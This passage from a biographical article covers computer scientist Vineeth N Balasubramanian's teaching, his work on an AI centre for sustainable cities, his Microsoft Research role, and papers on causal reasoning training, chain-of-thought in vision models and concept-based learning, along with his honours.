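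The course includes his own research. The sixth week covers ways to explain what a network has learned, including Grad-CAM++, his group's heat-map method. The last week covers learning from few or no examples of a class, and how networks can resist small changes made to fool them. In 2022 the teaching assistants added code to accompany the lectures.

Enrolment is free, but the certificate requires an in-person examination, which cost 1,000 rupees in 2023. To earn the certificate, a student needed at least 30 of the 75 marks for the examination and 10 of the 25 for assignments.

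Since 2024 he has also taught the subject in IIT Madras's online data science degree, whose *Degree Level Course* page lists him as an instructor under the name Vineeth N B.

His teaching at IIT Hyderabad changed along with his research. He started with database systems in 2013, then taught linear algebra and computer vision, and was teaching deep learning by 2017. In 2021 he taught a course on causal inference, the subject behind his group's work on causal attribution. In 2023 he taught the institute-wide introduction to programming for first-year students.

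IIT Hyderabad gave him its Teaching Excellence Award in 2017 and again in 2021. The computer science department's *Awards & Honours* record confirms the first, which he received at the institute's ninth Foundation Day. The second is listed in his CV and on his own *Awards* page. The department based its 2019 teaching awards on students' feedback, and may have done the same for his.

He has kept some teaching duties during his leave at Microsoft Research. According to his CV, he taught a research methods course in spring 2025 and became coordinator of the institute's MTech in Data Science for working professionals that year. He had taught on the programme since 2015. The CV is the only source for his role as coordinator.

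### The AI centre for sustainable cities

In 2024 Balasubramanian managed IIT Hyderabad's part in a national competition to set up AI research centres. The Indian government had approved 9.9 billion rupees over five years for three centres, covering agriculture, health and sustainable cities. Under the rules in the Ministry of Education's *AI Centres of Excellence (CoE)* (2023), each leading institute had to assemble partners, including companies and public bodies that would use the results.

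Each team chosen for the first phase would receive 20 million rupees and have six months to build a proof of concept. One team in each field would then lead a second phase worth about 3.1 billion rupees. For cities, the ministry suggested targets such as cutting energy use in chosen sectors by 15% and commuting time by 20%.

IIT Kanpur's *Sustainable Cities* gives the number of proposals and first-phase teams. The Ministry of Education's *Shri Dharmendra Pradhan announces 3 Centres of Excellence in AI in Healthcare* (2024) names the institutes that went on to lead the centres.

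| Field | Proposals | First-phase teams | Leader of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 24 | 4 | AIIMS and IIT Delhi |
| Agriculture | 16 | 2 | IIT Ropar |
| Sustainable cities | 15 | 5 | IIT Kanpur |

IIT Hyderabad was one of the five cities teams. Balasubramanian's CV describes the award as one of 11 from 55 proposals. That is correct for the whole competition, but the success rate in his field was higher, at a third. He was chief project manager from March to October 2024.

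According to IIT Hyderabad's *Project AiSwARYAM*, governments had growing amounts of digital data about cities but few tools that officials could use easily. For AiSwARYAM, the team planned shared software that could take in data from different municipal bodies, make predictions and flag places with unusually high pollution, congestion or accident rates. Methods for finding such anomalies already existed, so the team could concentrate on putting them into practice. It also planned components for explaining the results, checking their fairness and protecting privacy.

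A second project would use computer vision to sort waste and software to plan collection routes. The clearest finished product was a digital twin of one of the institute's academic buildings, a virtual model that tracks its energy use in real time. IIT Hyderabad presents the twin as an example for the rest of the campus but gives no figure for energy saved, so its practical benefit is still uncertain.

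In October 2024 the ministry chose IIT Kanpur to lead the cities centre. Balasubramanian wrote on his home page that Hyderabad's efforts had been "selected for Phase 2", coordinated by Kanpur, so his institute missed the leading role but joined the second phase as a partner. *IIT-Kanpur's AI-driven CoE for Sustainable Cities to address existing problems* (Minhas, 2024) listed IIT Hyderabad alongside five other academic partners, including the Indian Institute of Science and Princeton University.

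The two institutes' plans had a good deal in common. In the first phase, Kanpur's team worked on air quality, energy, mobility, water and software for city administration, and used digital twins, according to IIT Kanpur's *Centre of excellence in artificial intelligence for sustainable cities*. The second phase was due to start in January 2025 and run for four and a half years, with work on energy forecasts, air quality, floods and traffic. Balasubramanian's term as project manager had ended by then. The Airawat Research Foundation, a not-for-profit body at IIT Kanpur, now runs the centre.

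## Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft Research and national honours, 2022 to 2026

From October 2022 to July 2023, soon after his term as head of the AI department, Balasubramanian was visiting faculty at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He held a Fulbright-Nehru fellowship, part of an exchange programme funded jointly by the Indian and US governments. According to USIEF, the foundation that runs the programme in India, he planned to develop trustworthy models with built-in causal reasoning and to bring causality and robustness into explanations of deep neural networks. The dates and place come from his CV, as the foundation's profile does not name a host university.

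Balasubramanian then published three papers with Fernando de la Torre, a computer vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon. The first, in October 2023, was on learning to recognise new hand gestures without keeping the data for the old ones. The other two, in 2024, were on adapting a model to a new kind of data without labels and on adding new categories over time to models that recognise human actions. K J Joseph and Prachi Garg, who had both already published with Balasubramanian, co-wrote two of the three.

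These papers continued his group's work on limited labels and continual learning, and had little to do with the causal plan. He did lecture on causality in explainable AI at Carnegie Mellon and Purdue in early 2023, but he did most of his causal research with his students in Hyderabad and with Microsoft. In December 2024, for example, he and his doctoral student Abbavaram Gowtham Reddy presented a way to detect and measure confounding, in which a shared cause makes two things look directly related.

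IIT Hyderabad gave him its Research Excellence Award in April 2023 and promoted him to Professor that October.

### From Microsoft grants to a Microsoft post

Balasubramanian had worked with Microsoft for four years before he joined it. His CV lists funding of 2 million rupees from July 2020 to study adversarial robustness, under a Microsoft Research scheme for postdoctoral fellowships. A grant of 1.5 million rupees from July 2022 supported work on algorithmic recourse, which covers methods for showing people what they could change to get a different decision from a model. From November 2023 he had $20,000 worth of access to GPT models for research on causal inference.

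These sums were small compared with the funding for his road-safety project, and the joint papers are better evidence of a close connection. His main collaborator was Amit Sharma of Microsoft Research India. In January 2022, Balasubramanian, Sharma and Saloni Dash published a method for finding and reducing bias in image classifiers. It used counterfactuals, which show what a classifier's output would have been if one thing had been different. That July, Balasubramanian, Sharma and two doctoral students presented a way to train networks so that the causal effects they learn match what experts already know. This extended the group's causal attribution work from explaining a finished network to shaping one during training. Another Microsoft researcher, Amit Deshpande, worked on adversarial attacks with Balasubramanian and his postdoctoral researcher Sandesh Kamath, and their paper won a best-paper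 award at an Indian data science conference in 2022.

In October 2024 Balasubramanian became a Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research India. He is on what his home page calls "long leave" from IIT Hyderabad, where he has continued to supervise students. One of his two main aims, according to his Microsoft profile, is to design and evaluate foundation models (large general-purpose networks) that handle images as well as text. The other concerns large reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. He also works on retrieving information for language models and on applications in trustworthy AI and healthcare.

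He has kept his ties to his Hyderabad group while at Microsoft. Microsoft Research India has given PhD awards to two of his Hyderabad students, Sai Srinivas Kancheti in 2024 and Deepika Vemuri in 2026. Each is the lead author of one of the 2026 papers described below.

### Teaching a language model causal rules

Balasubramanian worked on one paper with Sharma mostly at IIT Hyderabad and, after the move, at Microsoft. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a language model could learn a causal rule from worked examples of the rule, without any measurements of the world. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025.

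They began with transitivity:

(X → Y) and (Y → Z) ⟹ X → Z

Each training example has a premise, a question and an answer. For example, if the premise is that A causes B and B causes C, the question might be whether A causes C, and the answer would be yes. A program can easily produce such examples by changing the names, the number of variables and the direction of the arrows.

The researchers trained a network of 67 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths) from scratch, so it could not have been trained on the rule before. They used about 175,000 examples, all chains of three to six variables. In one training set, every arrow pointed the same way along the chain. Other sets included chains with some arrows reversed at random. The hardest chain test combined reversed arrows, shuffled sentences and chains of up to nine variables. The larger models in the comparison were given no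 examples before answering, and guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | 3 variables | 6 variables | 9 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini Pro | 75% | 76% | 74% |
| Phi-3 | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Small network, mixed arrows | 100% | 86% | 76% |
| Small network, one-way chains only | 78% | 65% | 61% |

Variety in the training data clearly mattered. With nine variables, the small network scored 15 points higher after training on mixed arrows than after training on one-way chains. It also did better than chance on branching graphs, which were missing from its training, scoring 68% at 12 variables. This is impressive for a model less than a fiftieth the size of Phi-3, the smallest rival. But GPT-4 led by 14 points on the longest chains and by 18 on the 12-variable branching graphs. Vashishtha and colleagues are therefore too generous on this rule when they describe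 the small network in their conference abstract as "at par (or even better)" compared with models including GPT-4.

The other rule was d-separation, a way to determine from a causal graph whether two variables become independent once certain others are known. It requires checking every path between the two. A known variable blocks a path if it is a link in a chain or a common cause. A common effect blocks the path unless it, or something it causes, is known. On branching graphs of five variables, the small network scored 70% and GPT-4 scored 53%. On graphs of 12 variables, both scored 52%, barely better than guessing.

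The researchers then gave Llama, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, the same kind of training. Its d-separation score rose from 47% to 80% on the five-variable graphs and from 48% to 67% on the 12-variable graphs. They also tested it on two existing benchmarks that it had not trained on.

On CLEAR, a set of causal reasoning questions, the d-separation training raised Llama's score from 60% to 70% on yes/no questions and from 33% to 50% on multiple choice, ahead of GPT-4 on both. The paper's introduction gives the starting yes/no score as 30%, but the results table gives 60%. All these scores are close to multiples of one-thirtieth. If each test had 30 questions, the yes/no gain was three more correct answers.

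In the other test, Corr2Cause, a model must use statements about correlation to decide whether a causal claim is true. Training on transitivity raised Llama's F1 score from 0.18 to 0.37, while GPT-4 scored 0.29. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true claims the model finds. Llama's precision was only 0.28 after this training, so almost three in four of its "yes" answers were wrong. Training on d-separation raised F1 only to 0.20, although the task depends on that rule. Learning a rule from examples therefore helped with harder problems, but unevenly.

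Balasubramanian and Sharma have kept working on the question. Their 2026 workshop paper with Abhirath Sangala, on language models' causal reasoning in controlled artificial worlds, won an outstanding-paper award.

### When written reasoning makes vision worse

Balasubramanian co-authored *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026). In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The method has worked well in mathematics and logic, and developers now train some models to reason this way by default. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues tested whether it also helps with questions about where things are in a picture. Kancheti did the work while at Microsoft Research India, and the team presented the paper in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

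The main study tested 17 models on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about position, depth, viewpoint and movement. The researchers compared each model's accuracy with and without an instruction to reason first. Eight of the models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training in visual reasoning, so the researchers could see what that training had added.

In a separate test, the researchers replaced every picture with a blank grey image and added the option "cannot determine", which was always correct. The last column below gives the share of correct answers on this test when the models reasoned before answering.

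| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Correct on blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (starting model) | 59.68% | 62.68% | 43.40% |
| GThinker | 62.52% | 39.38% | 5.55% |
| R1-Onevision | 46.88% | 47.84% | 11.22% |
| ViGoRL | 60.68% | 62.52% | 30.95% |
| VL-Rethinker | 60.99% | 62.18% | 47.73% |
| Vision-G1 | 63.26% | 62.85% | 25.28% |
| Vision-R1 | 58.86% | 59.60% | 7.29% |
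| TreeVGR | 61.11% | 62.60% | 11.35% |
| ThinkLite | 62.61% | 62.74% | 36.00% |

The starting model scored three points lower when it reasoned first, and did worse on 11 of the 13 collections. Six of the eight specialised models also scored higher without reasoning, but by less than two points each. GThinker scored far lower without reasoning, mostly because it often produced garbled output when told to answer directly.

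Vision-G1 was the only model that beat the starting model's direct answers when it reasoned as it had been trained to. Two others fell short by less than 0.2 points, so the extra training neither helped nor hurt them much.

On blank images, the starting model chose "cannot determine" 76% of the time when prompted to answer directly and 43% when prompted to reason first, with no other change. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, ViGoRL described an entrance at the bottom of an empty grey picture and gave its coordinates. Training that rewards a model for picking the right option could also teach it never to decline, which may be a second cause of some specialised models' very low scores.

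The word "degrades" is too strong for the proprietary models in the paper. Three of the five GPT models scored higher with reasoning, by at most half a point, while GPT-5 lost 0.65 points and GPT-5-nano lost 1.23. Kancheti and colleagues suggested that shorter reasoning protected these models. GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per answer, compared with about 3,600 for one open model.

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, argues instead that models mostly stop using the picture once they have written down where things are. Zhang kept each model's reasoning fixed, removed its conclusion and swapped in a picture with the depth order reversed. Across seven open models, the swap moved the answers by only 2 to 9 points on Zhang's scale, compared with up to 77 points when the models answered directly. Length alone was not the problem, since neutral filler text as long as the reasoning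 barely changed the accuracy of eight open models. However, Zhang studied short reasoning, so long, repetitive reasoning could still do additional harm.

Zhang also found that written reasoning did not hurt six leading closed models. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new picture even when it contradicted what they had written. The loss that Kancheti and colleagues measured is therefore mainly a weakness of open models, not a general limit on reasoning in words.

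Kancheti and colleagues had proposed checking each reasoning step against the picture, and rewarding models during training for steps grounded in it. Balasubramanian's CV lists a paper on the checking approach in September 2026 and one on the training approach in October.

### Concepts from general to specific

The Hyderabad group has also continued its work on concept-based models, which predict through intermediate features that people can name. In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, presented at ICML in July 2026, Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) build on the fact that some sets of features are more general than others. Cats, dogs and tigers are all animals and vertebrates, but only cats and tigers are also feline. Their method spreads the concepts through the network, whereas most earlier models learn them all at one layer, just before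 the final answer.

The method first builds a lattice, a hierarchy in which each entry pairs a group of classes with all the features they share. It then measures how finely each stage of the network separates the classes, and matches the stage to a level of the lattice. Early stages, which still mix many classes together, learn the general features. Each stage narrows the options for the next one:

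ŝⱼ = sⱼ · σ(sⱼ₋₁)

Here sⱼ holds the class scores at stage j, and σ turns the previous stage's scores into numbers between 0 and 1. A class that scores very low at one stage therefore gets little weight at the next.

The new model scored 91.88% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, against 88.27% for a standard concept bottleneck model, with the same amount of computation. It also beat the standard model on AwA2, a collection of animal pictures (92.13% to 90.36%), and on CIFAR-100 (79.47% to 76.63%), though it was not the most accurate model on either. When it made a mistake, correcting concepts at the stage where the true class had dropped out worked better than correcting them only at the end.

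Unlike the group's earlier ante-hoc model, this one bases its answer on the concepts. The concepts could still mislead if their scores carried information beyond their names, a problem known as leakage. To test for this, the researchers switched off 1% of the features. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 60.57%, which they took as a sign that the model depends on its concepts. A version that used a hierarchy written by GPT-4 fell only from 91.47% to 89.20%.

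On AwA2, the only one of the three datasets with features chosen by experts, the lattice model barely changed, from 92.13% to 91.51%, so by the researchers' own test it may leak there too. The large fall on ImageNet also suggests that a few wrong concepts could ruin many predictions.

### National honours

In 2024, the Indian National Science Academy made Balasubramanian an Associate Fellow, which he announced in May, and the Indian National Academy of Engineering made him a Fellow, which he announced in December. Neither his CV nor his home page specifies which work earned him these honours. He now sits on the engineering academy's committee for computer engineering and information technology.

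He received the National Award to Teachers from the President of India on Teachers' Day in September 2025. According to the Ministry of Education's *Department of Higher Education selects 21 teachers from Higher Education Institutions* (2025), he was one of 21 recipients from universities, colleges and polytechnics. Only one other came from an IIT. Until 2023, the award was only for schoolteachers.

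A screening committee drew up a shortlist and a national jury chose the winners. They gave most weight to effective teaching and outreach, but also considered research and consultancy. The official list gives each winner's name, institution and state, but no citation. Balasubramanian's free online course on computer vision fits the outreach criterion well and may have counted in his favour. IIT Hyderabad's computer science department also recorded the award.

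The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence made him a Senior Member in 2023, one of 15 people it chose worldwide that year, according to his CV.

### Positions in late 2026

Balasubramanian still holds his posts at Microsoft Research India and IIT Hyderabad. According to his CV, he also co-founded Avartan Labs in Hyderabad in June 2025. The CV is the only source for this role and does not describe the company's work.

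He is an associate editor of the journals *International Journal of Computer Vision* and *Pattern Recognition*. In 2026 he oversaw the review of groups of papers as an area chair for several of the main conferences on machine learning and computer vision, including NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR. NeurIPS also made him its chair for accessibility and the next generation of researchers. He is a general chair of the 2026 data science conference run by the Indian data-mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery, and has been on the steering committee of the Asian Conference on Machine Learning since 2023. He also advises the research foundation of Apollo Hospitals, an Indian hospital company.

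As of August 2026, his CV listed 222 peer-reviewed publications: 26 journal articles and book chapters, 94 papers at highly ranked conferences, and 102 at other conferences and workshops. It also listed 13,833 citations and an h-index of 46, meaning 46 of his publications had at least 46 citations each.
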